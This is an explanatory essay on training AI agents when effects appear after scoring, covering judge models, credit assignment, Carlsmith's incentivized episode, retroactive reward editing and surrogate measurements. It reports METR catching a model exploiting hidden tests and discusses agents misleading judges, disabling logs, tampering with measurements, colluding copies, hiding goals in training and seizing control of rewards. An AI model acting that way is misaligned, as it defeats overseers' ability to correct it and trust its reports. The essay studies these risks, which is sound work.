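# Judging AI actions whose consequences appear after the evaluation ends

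## Actions whose effects arrive after they are scored

AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, now write code, draw up plans and run parts of businesses. Many effects of this work appear weeks or months after the agent finishes, but training requires a score for each action almost immediately.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a company's invoices. The agent copies the tax calculation into a second file and corrects the copy. Every test passes and the invoices come out right. For the next six months, somebody has to find and update both versions whenever the tax rules change, and the team loses days when somebody forgets one. Programmers use the term technical debt for the extra work that a change made to meet an immediate need creates later. The patch received full marks on the first day, and its score doesn't change when these problems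 appear.

It keeps them because the evaluation window, the period after an action when events can still affect its score, has closed. For the patch, the window lasts a few minutes, until the tests finish running.

### How scores become behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. Researchers call the model the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing actions, and they call the score the reward. In one common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the policy attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually rescaled. Training makes text from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and text from those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of four attempts pass the tests (reward 1) and two fail (reward 0), the average is 0.5, so before rescaling the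 advantages are +0.5 for the passes and −0.5 for the failures.

Suppose one of the two passing patches is the copied tax calculation and the other is a clean repair. Both get an advantage of +0.5, so training strengthens both equally. But copying touches less existing code, so it may pass the tests slightly more often than a proper repair. If it does, copying receives more positive advantages over thousands of tasks, and the policy drifts towards it even if nobody intends this.

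A score for a whole attempt also doesn't show which part of the attempt earned it. Working out which earlier action caused a later result is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, traces how this problem has grown. Training on human preferences in 2022 and 2023 scored single answers of about 500 tokens (word fragments). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens on a mathematics competition. Agents take from ten to over a hundred turns, and in one software engineering setup they averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The training method GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Tracing a slowdown that appears six months after the run also means sorting through everything else the team did in between.

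Policies also find ways to a high score that the designer would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal one task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same agent setup. The copied tax calculation is a related but milder problem, because the agent broke no rule and the tests measured what their writers intended. Some reward hacks take one action and others need several that work together, which affects how a developer can prevent them.

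### What a judge receives and returns

A program can test code. It can't test a hiring plan or a reply to an angry customer, so developers often rely on a judge: a person or language model that scores an action. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a typical arrangement with a language model as judge. The judge receives the request $x$, the policy's output $o$ and one criterion $c$ from a rubric, for instance that the plan stays within budget. It returns True or False. The designer has attached a weight $w$ to the criterion, and the reward is

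$$r(x,o) = \begin{cases} w & \text{if the judge returns True} \\ 0 & \text{if it returns False.} \end{cases}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other formats: an absolute score for one response, a choice between two responses, and a grade against a reference answer. The prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) has the judge write detailed feedback before giving a whole-number score from 0 to 4. None of these formats includes a record of what the output led to. A criterion can cover whether the code will be easy to maintain, but a judge that answers True is making a forecast.

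The choice of judge affects how well the trained model performs. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and the trained models' scores differed substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge, but giving confident judges more weight and leaving out answers on which the judges disagreed strongly did do better. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that a better judge does not always improve the model it trains by a larger amount, so choosing the most accurate judge may not work.

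### Why training cannot wait

Waiting to score actions until their effects appear would make reinforcement learning very slow, because training happens in rounds. In each round, the model acts, receives scores and is updated, and the next round needs new attempts from the updated model. A developer can run thousands of attempts in parallel within a round, but has to run the rounds one after another. If each round waited six months for its scores, a hundred rounds would take fifty years. The developer could train a new model on an old model's attempts, but those attempts show the old model's habits, and the new model has different habits to correct.

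Some outcomes cannot be hurried. Silver and Sutton (2025), two pioneers of reinforcement learning, point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a new drug still needs trials in patients. They think this slowness might limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Slow feedback already affects current models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

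### Four reasons an effect escapes the score

In the invoice example, the consequences arrive too late to be scored, and the same happens in real software projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the first month, these projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected without Cursor, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. Both increases lasted, and the paper's statistical model links them to slower work later. A score at the end of the first month would have included the faster output but missed most of the harm. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when models were much weaker than today's, but *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) finds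 that complexity also rises with more autonomous coding agents, even in projects that got no lasting speed from them.

Other effects arrive promptly but spread so thinly that nobody notices them. Suppose an agent that plans a retailer's deliveries sends every van through one neighbourhood, and 20,000 residents each lose a minute a day, more than 300 hours in total. No resident complains about a minute, and the retailer, which scores the agent, sees faster deliveries. The residents are outside parties, meaning people affected by an action they neither requested nor scored.

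An action's effect can also be hard to separate from other causes. Projects that adopt Cursor may already be growing faster than others, in which case a before-and-after comparison would overstate Cursor's effect. To account for this, He et al. compared changes in 806 projects that adopted Cursor with changes in 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt it during the period. This method doesn't work for a single patch, because no one can observe what would have happened at the same company if it hadn't merged the patch.

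Zhang gives a short proof of how bad the mixing can get, and it can be applied to patches. In this version, half of all codebases are fragile, but the logs do not record which. The agent makes careful fixes to fragile codebases and quick fixes to sturdy ones, and every fix succeeds. One possibility is that quick fixes would have broken the fragile codebases, while either fix would have worked on the sturdy ones. In that case, careful fixes everywhere would always succeed, and quick fixes everywhere would succeed half the time. Another possibility is that careful fixes would have broken the sturdy codebases, while either fix would have worked on the fragile ones. Quick fixes everywhere would then always succeed, and careful fixes everywhere would succeed half the time. Both possibilities produce identical logs, so no amount of logged data can show whether careful fixes help or hurt. Trying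 both fixes from the same restored starting point would show this, which is possible in a simulator but not in a working company.

Sometimes the text a judge receives contains the cause of a later failure, but the judge doesn't recognize it. For example, a patch might make two database operations lock the same two tables in opposite orders. A database specialist reading the patch would see that the operations will eventually block each other under heavy traffic, but a judge without that knowledge returns True.

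These problems need different fixes. Waiting longer before scoring helps when effects arrive late. It does little to account for the minutes that delayed residents lose, which someone has to go out and measure, and it makes causes harder to separate because more of them accumulate each month. The database patch can be scored without waiting if the developer can find a better judge.

### Judging before, judging after, and judging with hindsight

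An immediate assessment is a score that a judge gives an action before anyone knows its later effects. Delayed outcome feedback is a score based on what happened after the action. In Silver and Sutton's example, an expert who rates a cake recipe gives what they call "human prejudgement", while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies a reward grounded in the consequence. A person can therefore give either kind of score, depending on whether the result is known yet.

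A judge can score the patch now by predicting how it will affect next year's work. If the prediction turns out wrong, nothing corrects the score, because next year falls outside the incentivized episode, Joe Carlsmith's term for the period whose actual events can change the training updates a model receives.

Hindsight feedback falls between the two. It is a score that a judge gives after seeing a real or simulated outcome. Before scoring the invoice patch, the judge might read six months of the project's actual history, or six months of history that another model made up. The judge no longer has to forecast, but the judge's misunderstandings can still affect the score. Simulated history also removes the wait, but the score is then only as good as the simulation.

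Delayed outcome feedback is slow, and it also rewards whatever produces the measured outcome. If the measure is the number of complaints about the billing code, an AI can score as well by discouraging complaints as by writing good code.

### When the policy knows more than its judge

This matters more once the policy is more capable than the judge. A judge who knows more about software than the policy will catch most bad patches, and the ones it misses have little in common. A more capable policy can produce patches whose flaws the judge has no way of finding, and training makes whatever scores well more likely. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one bad patch in fifty before training. If those approved patches share some feature that makes them easier to write than good ones, the policy will write more of them, and the one-in-fifty rate will no longer predict how often the judge approves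 bad patches.

Good actions can also be underrated. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement, in which a human rates actions before seeing their consequences, puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues. This seems too strong as a general claim, since people can often recognise a solution they could not have found, such as a completed sudoku. The agent is therefore limited by what the judge can recognise, which may be well beyond what the judge can do. But the argument holds for strategies whose merit shows only in their consequences, because the judge cannot recognise that merit beforehand.

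Silver and Sutton would instead reward measured consequences, such as resting heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor, and let users' feedback adjust which measurements count. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to their paper, disputes that this would make agents safe. It accepts much of their picture of future agents but strongly rejects the idea that making such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare is a straightforward problem that Silver and Sutton already know how to solve.

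### How much agents now do unaided

The problem would have little practical importance if agents did only small jobs. METR tracks the size of the jobs by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes with 50% success. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other METR colleagues, put it at around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model that March, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Newsroom America, the doubling time on the plot before METR's November 2026 update was four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that November that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. With METR's earlier set of tasks, measurements above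 16 hours, or two working days for a professional, are unreliable, according to a May 2026 notice in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The November update adds tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the earlier set.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an agent can run alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than humans, as METR explains. The human used for comparison is a skilled contractor who is new to the project. The exact hours are also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor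 of 2.3 in either direction.

The more important limit for late effects is that METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. The time horizon therefore measures how much an agent can get done within an evaluation window and does not measure how the work affects a project afterwards. METR has also found that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of by program. Models are also still weak at some of the judgement needed to score long work. Newsroom America reports that METR's November tests asked models to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than humans.

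Several kinds of evidence bear on how to score such work. Theory can establish what each signal rewards when training succeeds, but not how far real training gets. Statisticians have worked out when an early measurement can stand in for a late outcome, but their assumptions may fail for a new kind of agent. Training experiments show what models learn from each signal, though only in settings small enough to run many times. Comparisons of early judgements with later results measure how good the forecasts are, but a forecast that was accurate on ordinary actions may fail once a policy trains against it. Simulated businesses and coding benchmarks with follow-up changes compress months of work into hours and leave out much of what a real company contains. Records of agents' merged code, and of what happens to users and outside parties, come from real conditions, but they also reflect every other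 cause at work in the same months.

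## What early judgement and late feedback each reward

Suppose a coding agent can repair a company's billing system with either of two patches. Patch A saves the team 4 hours now but requires 10 hours of maintenance over the next six months. Patch B saves 2 hours now and requires 1 hour later. Over the whole period, A loses the team 6 hours and B saves it 1, so the company would want training to make patches like B more likely. Whether training does so depends on where the score comes from.

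If the evaluation window closes on the first day, A scores 4 and B scores 2, so training favours A. A judge who forecasts maintenance costs can reverse this, even if the forecast is poor. If the judge foresees half of each patch's later cost, A scores 4 − 5 = −1 and B scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. In general, a judge who foresees a fraction $f$ of the later cost scores A at $4 - 10f$ and B at $2 - f$, so B scores higher once $f$ exceeds 2/9, or about 22%.

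That only works if the judge underestimates both patches by roughly the same proportion. The agent writes the description that the judge reads, and A beats B's score of 1.5 if its description gets the judge's estimate for A below 2.5 hours. For example, if the description persuades the judge that A will need only 1 hour of maintenance later, A scores 3. Descriptions that make maintenance look quick earn higher scores, so training makes them more common.

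With delayed outcome feedback, the description no longer affects the score. A gets −6 and B gets 1 whatever the judge would have thought. But the agent can now gain by changing the record. If patch A also disables the log of the team's maintenance hours, no hours are recorded against A, and it scores 4 to B's 1. A judge who scored the patch on the first day would have given no credit for disabling the log, and a careful judge might have marked the patch down for it.

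| How the company scores the patches | Patch A | Patch B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings inside the window only | 4 | 2 | A |
| Judge foresees half of the later cost | −1 | 1.5 | B |
| Same judge, persuaded that A's later cost is 1 | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| Observed outcome | −6 | 1 | B |
| Observed outcome, but A disables the log | 4 | 1 | A |

Outcomes in a real company are also noisy. Staff fall ill, tax rules change and other people's patches break things. Suppose these other causes add a standard deviation of 30 hours to each patch's measured result. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 7-hour difference between A and B at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs this many patches of each kind:

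$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{30}{7}\right)^2 \approx 290$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80%. Reinforcement learning adds up many small updates, whose errors partly cancel, instead of running a significance test, but the noise still slows it down. If the company compares a single A with a single B, A looks better about 43% of the time.

The judge who foresees half the cost sees a smaller gap between the patches, 2.5 hours instead of 7. But illness and tax changes add no noise to a forecast made on the first day. If the judge's scores scatter by less than about 11 hours, the company needs fewer scores than observed outcomes, and at a scatter of 5 hours about 63 patches of each kind are enough. So a mediocre forecast can be the better training signal, as long as A's descriptions don't consistently mislead the judge. Extra data reduces the noise in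 outcomes, but it doesn't correct a consistently misled judge.

### The incentivized episode

Developers usually divide training into episodes and give a reward at the end of each. A model trained this way can still have an incentive to affect what happens after the episode ends. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, explains why by separating two meanings of "episode".

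The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developer finds natural, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a user, or a patch. The incentivized episode depends instead on which later events can change the training updates. In Carlsmith's example, a training run starts on January 1 and ends on July 1. Its incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no update in the run could have depended on anything after July 1. It may be much shorter, as it is for patches that the company scores only once, when the tests finish.

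A developer can't find out the length of the incentivized episode by choosing a unit and calling it an episode. Carlsmith's example is a language model that learns to predict text one token at a time. The standard architecture lets computation at one token help with later tokens, so training rewards thinking beyond the next token even if the developer calls each prediction an episode.

The incentivized episode also limits only what training directly rewards, and a model can end up with goals that extend beyond the episode. Suppose a developer rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A model whose goal is to get as many coins as possible in that time does well, and so may a model whose goal is to get as many as possible over all time. Training may produce the longer-term goal if it is simpler for the network to represent, even though nothing that happens after ten minutes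 affects an update. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about the next trillion.

As long as rewards stay the same, training doesn't penalize a model for ignoring effects that appear after a short evaluation window, but the short window doesn't guarantee that the model will be short-sighted.

### Which algorithms reward a sacrifice for later

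Researchers can test whether training rewards an agent for its effects on later episodes. Carlsmith describes an agent whose episodes each last one day. Each day, it either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent trained to maximise each day's reward should take the point, but giving the points away every day would earn far more over a month.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran a version of this with very simple agents. In each round the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on its own choice in the round before:

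| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to give future rewards no weight, then checked whether the agent learned to cooperate anyway.

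With REINFORCE, a basic method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, agents almost always learned to defect. Carlsmith thinks this is because the method compares actions within a round and gives no credit to whatever behaviour led the agent into a good round. He isn't fully sure, because an agent that lands in a good round gets more reward than expected, and training might then strengthen the habits that brought it there. This mostly doesn't happen in Krueger and colleagues' test, because the agent can't observe its previous choice and picks each action at random with a certain probability. A good round therefore raises the reward for cooperating and for defecting by the same amount, and the effect cancels out on average.

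The same reasoning applies to GRPO, which compares several attempts at one task. If last month's patch left the codebase tidy, every attempt at this month's task benefits. The group average rises along with the individual rewards, so the advantages don't change and the earlier patch gets no credit.

Population-based training runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. When Krueger and colleagues added this outer layer of selection, agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals, even though the inner algorithm still gave no weight to future rewards. Using REINFORCE as the outer layer had the same effect, but only when it added up rewards over more than one round.

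Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every round, so a longer time horizon can't explain the cooperation. Krueger and colleagues hypothesize that selection favors cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, and so tends to be having a good round.

Krueger and colleagues found support for this in Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an average of the reward that has followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. When an agent has been cooperating, its cooperation is mostly followed by a reward of 0. If it switches to defecting, it gains 1/2 once and then gets −1/2 in every round, until the average for defecting drops and the agent switches back. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent settled into cooperating most of the time, with both averages near −0.07. However, this result needed a contrived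 start, in which the agent was given an artificial memory of defecting with a bad result and began in a good round. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect.

These agents are tiny, and the REINFORCE agent has only one adjustable number. The experiments show that a short-sighted reward doesn't guarantee a short-sighted learner, but not how strong the effect would be in a language model. Carlsmith expects outer layers of selection to be generally weaker than the updates inside training, but these layers are easy to add by accident. If a company trains twenty versions of a coding agent on first-day scores, then keeps the version whose patches needed the least maintenance after a year, events from that year affect which version is selected.

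A company might be pleased with a policy that gives up reward today for more reward later, since that policy is closer to writing patch B. But Krueger and colleagues treat cooperation as a failure of the test, because the same tendency can lead to results that nobody wants. In their simulated news service, a recommender was scored on predicting what users would click. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. A recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting its audience better or by getting an audience that is easier to predict, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish the two. Among learners with less than 60% accuracy, population-based training didn't increase these shifts, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the opportunity.

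Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of any sacrifice. This brought cooperation in the simple tests down to nearly the level of the basic algorithms, with exceptions of up to 20% in small populations, and it stopped any Q-learning agent from cooperating most of the time. It didn't work in the news service, where the copies came to differ and an approach that suited one audience no longer suited another.

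### When agents share a codebase

Episodes interact whenever several agents work on the same project. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) examines whether models that have come to want reward for its own sake would want it only for the current episode or also for other copies of themselves. In its example, a group of agents work on separate subtasks in a shared codebase. If the developer rewards each agent for its own subtask, an agent that stops to help another loses reward, so training discourages helping.

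According to the post, this is useful because a model that wants reward for all its copies may work with them to deceive its developers. Training could also fail to remove this wish and instead teach the model to hide it until training ends. For near-future models that seek reward, the post tentatively estimates a 55% chance that they seek it only within the episode, a 25% chance that they seek it more widely but hide this in training, and a 20% chance that they seek it more widely without hiding it. These are one author's guesses, and they rest partly on the view that a model's idea of "itself" is easy to change.

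Rewarding each subtask separately has a drawback that the post doesn't discuss. It discourages collusion between copies, but it also discourages patch B, because leaving code tidy for the next agent helps somebody else's episode too.

### What changes when the judge can forecast

Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode by events that have happened, and this definition is hard to apply when a model is trained on forecasts. Suppose an agent submits a patch in January, a judge predicts in February what its consequences will be by July, and the developer uses the prediction to update the model in March. If the judge were always right, the update would be identical to one made in August from the actual consequences, so information about July would in effect have reached the model in March.

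Carlsmith doesn't count forecasts of July's consequences, so July stays outside the incentivized episode. The distinction between forecasts and observed outcomes matters when the judge is wrong, because forecasts train the policy towards what the judge believes about July, while observed outcomes train it towards what the July records contain.

Developers have a strong reason to rely on forecasts anyway. Carlsmith considers a company that wants an AI to maximise its profit over a year. The company can't wait a year for every reward, so it can instead reward each action at once according to the profit that action seems likely to bring. If the assessor is good enough and hard to manipulate, the AI does best by really working towards profit, much as an employee gains little from trying to impress a perceptive manager. If the assessor is weaker, the AI may instead learn to get good assessments.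 The MONA training method relies on forecasts of this kind.

Carlsmith also expects forecasts to make goals harder to tell apart. An assessor may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will harm other people along the way. A reward based on what happened after three years could distinguish success with harm from success without it, but only if somebody measures the harm, which the company's own accounts may not show.

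Longer episodes also give a model more time to seize control of the scoring process. If training rewards a model for what happens within a month, a model that cares about reward has a reason to seize control whenever it could do so within that month. Carlsmith thinks that long episodes, and short episodes scored by long-range forecasts, both make a model more likely to develop goals that reach beyond training, because both get it used to reasoning about distant consequences, though he calls part of this intuition hazy. He therefore asks whether developers need models with long-term goals at all, since a company could pursue a year-long aim by using an AI that is rewarded immediately for each plan it proposes.

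### Scoring now and correcting later

A developer can combine the two signals by training on the judge's first-day score for the patch, then changing that score when better information arrives. Suppose the persuaded judge gives A a 3 in January. In July the maintenance record shows a loss of 6 hours, so the developer changes the stored score to −6 and trains on the same patch again. Training doesn't pause in the meantime, but the incentivized episode now lasts at least six months.

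This idea of retroactive reward editing came up in the discussion of Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). The post imagines a company, Magma, that trains a powerful model, Alex, with human feedback on many kinds of tasks. The post's appendices already include retroactive punishment. If Alex bribed an employee to alter its rewards and Magma found out later, Alex would probably receive a large negative reward.

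One reader replied that Alex would probably care mostly about the near term, because near-term results are easier to train on and a company in a race would favour training it can do quickly. The reader mentioned the researcher Carl Shulman's point about retroactive punishment as one way Alex could become more far-sighted, but didn't think it was close to the default.

Cotra answered that retroactive editing was "actually pretty default", and that developers would use it to improve the scores of ordinary actions as well as to punish misconduct. Even if an episode lasted an hour, she expected Magma to calculate its reward as late as possible, because this would make Alex better at long-range planning, which Magma would badly want. Editing wouldn't slow training down, because Magma could always train on its current best guess of the reward. The reader conceded that retroactive editing was likely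 and asked whether Alex would then typically care about outcomes months in the future, which seemed close to what would make Alex a major danger.

The danger, as Cotra described it in another exchange, is that training would select models for the reward they have after every edit, however late. If such a model found a series of actions that scored badly at first but ended with it controlling the datacentre, where it could set its own rewards, it would take them. A second reader objected that this assumes a model that wants reward for its own sake, and that a model that had learned to care about not hurting people would not care how its stored scores later changed. Cotra replied that the argument rests on a weaker assumption. Each late correction makes the model behave better by the standards of the later judgement, and the model could achieve this by caring more about long-run reward or about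 something that long-run reward brings, such as more copies of itself. The reader accepted that models would come to value longer-term things, but still doubted that those things would be harmful.

In *Mechanism 1: Shifting horizon length in response to short-horizon tampering*, a comment on a different post, alignment researcher Paul Christiano raises a similar worry with a more ordinary example. A business wants its AI to write good code. It can judge the code by reading it, or by running it and seeing what users report in the first hour. Running it is usually more informative, but then training also selects for code that hides trouble, tampers with logs or discourages users from reporting problems. When the business discovers some of this weeks later, it will naturally add the cases to the training data as examples of what not to do. The AI may learn to leave the measurements alone, or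 it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the business would eventually catch. In the second case, the business has unintentionally trained an AI to plan around discoveries months away.

Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data. It can happen even without training on the late discoveries. If 95% of a company's AI systems have short-term goals and take every chance to tamper, while 5% have long-term goals and behave well for now, a company that discards the systems it catches will keep the 5%. His wild guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods. One reply argued that businesses would notice tampering because it would hurt their own results. Christiano agreed that it would probably cause them some annoyance, but he worried that they would respond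 by fine-tuning, which he thought could often remove any problem common enough to notice.

None of these exchanges reports an experiment. Cotra's argument that editing is the natural thing to do seems right for mistakes that surface within days, when the developer is still training the same model, but it is weaker for patch A. By July the developer may have replaced the model, and the corrected scores would then train a successor on patches it didn't write. There would also be few corrected scores compared with millions of immediate ones. It is unknown whether so few late corrections would teach a model to plan months ahead. They might mostly teach it to recognise copied tax calculations, which is what the company wanted.

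### How much can go wrong before retraining

Late correction is enough if nothing terrible happens before the correction arrives. To define when this holds, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the system's average behaviour over a long time matters. An AI in such a situation can't take control of resources or corrupt its own training faster than its developers can retrain it.

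The formal version has an AI that makes $T$ decisions in a row. For each decision, take the expected value of everything that follows if the AI gives a certain output now and behaves as its developers would want from then on. The stake $\rho$ is the largest difference that one choice of output can make to this value. The latency $k$ is the number of decisions that pass before the developer can train on the results: when the AI makes decision $t + k$, its training has covered everything up to decision $t$. The product $\rho k$ is then the most damage the AI can do before retraining reaches it. Christiano's goal is that the AI's total result should fall short of a well-behaved model's by no more than

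$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

where the $O$ means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. The shortfall grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the AI keeps working. The reasoning borrows from online learning, the theory of algorithms that make decisions and learn from them one at a time. When the input changes, the AI does badly for a while, retraining corrects it, and the cost of adapting stays small compared with the total. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simple problems in which every downhill path leads to the best solution. Neural networks aren't like that, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar for them.

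The formula shows how much delay matters. Dividing the bound by $\rho T$, the most that $T$ decisions could lose, gives $k/\sqrt{T}$, ignoring the constant. For a million decisions and a latency of 100, this is 0.1, so the AI loses at most a tenth of what it could have lost. With a latency of 10,000 it is 10, so the bound guarantees nothing, because the loss can't exceed the maximum anyway.

Latency is measured in decisions rather than days, so for the same delay in days, a busier agent has a longer latency. If a company's agents merge 1,000 patches a day and maintenance costs take 180 days to appear, the latency $k$ is 180,000 decisions. The bound doesn't fall below the maximum possible loss until the agents have made $k^2$ decisions (about 32 billion), which would take about 89,000 years.

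That figure reflects the bound more than the agents. In the simple problems where the theory holds, the developer could run $k$ separate learners and let them take turns. Each learner would have its feedback before its next turn, and the combined shortfall would be about $\rho\sqrt{kT}$. Dividing by $\rho T$ gives $\sqrt{k/T}$, which for a million decisions and a latency of 10,000 is 0.1 instead of 10. The company with 1,000 patches a day would still need about 49 years to bring its shortfall down to a tenth of the maximum. Real agents can learn faster than a worst-case guarantee implies, particularly if early signs of trouble, which statisticians call surrogates, let the developer act before the full consequences appear.

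A large stake is harder to deal with than a long delay. If a typical patch can waste at most 10 hours and the latency is 100 patches, the company risks losing 1,000 hours before it can retrain, which it can probably survive. If a single patch could delete every customer record, $\rho$ is the value of the whole company, and even a latency of one decision is too long. The company has to catch such a patch before it runs, and outcome feedback can't help with that because it comes only afterward.

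Christiano's argument depends on the developer being able to calculate the value of each decision, but he says plainly that nobody can, since the best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years. He therefore aims only for the AI to do as well in expectation as a well-behaved model, given what one can know at the time, and makes no promise about how things turn out. This means the two patches again depend largely on the judge's forecast.

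He also warns that a situation can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. In a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days, AI systems could still do enormous harm if people didn't understand what the systems were doing. Things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces" without anyone recognising a single piece as harmful. Retraining would be quick enough to stop the harm, but nobody would know which decisions to penalise.

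## When early measurements can stand in for late outcomes

A developer who can't wait six months to see a patch's effects may be able to measure something in the first week that predicts them. Medical researchers often do this. A cancer drug is meant to keep patients alive, but a trial may take years to show whether it does, so researchers measure whether tumours shrink. Tumour size is then a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of a late outcome.

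A surrogate needs to do more than correlate with the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition, now called the Prentice criterion: once you know the surrogate, the treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome. With $W$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $Y$ for the outcome, this is

$$Y \perp W \mid S$$

which reads "$Y$ is independent of $W$, given $S$". Take all the patients in a trial whose tumours shrank by half. Under the criterion, those who took the drug live as long, on average, as those who took a placebo.

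The criterion fails if the drug also damages the heart, because treated patients then die sooner than untreated patients with the same tumours. It can fail even if the drug has no side effects. A patient whose tumour halves on a placebo may have an unusually strong immune system, and so may outlive a patient whose tumour shrank only because of the drug.

### The surrogate index

One early measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into one prediction of the late outcome. The method needs an experiment, which may be too recent for the late outcome to be known, and older records that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome. The older records needn't include the treatment.

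*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) explains the method using the example of a cash transfer to the parents of eight-year-olds. Researchers want to know whether the money helps the children finish high school at 18, but have followed them only to age 10.

1. In the older records, they fit a formula that predicts graduation from measurements at age 10, such as school enrolment and test scores.
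2. They apply the formula to every child in the experiment. The child's predicted chance of graduating is the surrogate index.
3. They compare the average index of children whose parents received money with that of children whose parents didn't.

Suppose that in the older records, enrolment at age 10 goes with a 30-point higher chance of graduating, and each standard deviation of test scores with a 10-point higher chance. In the experiment, the money raises enrolment by 5 percentage points and test scores by 0.2 standard deviations. The estimated effect on graduation is

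$$0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.2 = 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points, eight years before anyone graduates.

The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold. Below, $X$ is background information such as the parents' education, $P$ indicates whether a child is in the experiment ($E$) or the older records, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the outcomes a child would have with and without the money.

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
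|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Among similar children, who gets the money is unrelated to how they would turn out | $W \perp (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) \mid X, P = E$ |
| Surrogacy | Given the early measurements, the money tells you nothing more about graduation | $W \perp Y \mid S, X, P = E$ |
| Comparability | The same early measurements predict the same outcomes in both datasets | $P \perp Y \mid S, X$ |

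Random assignment ensures unconfoundedness. The other two assumptions are harder to defend, and the researchers can't test them with these data because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome. If the money also improves children's social skills, which nobody measured, and this adds 2 points to the graduation rate, the index misses them and the true effect is 5.5 points. If the older records come from a region where enrolment matters more, the 0.30 is too high.

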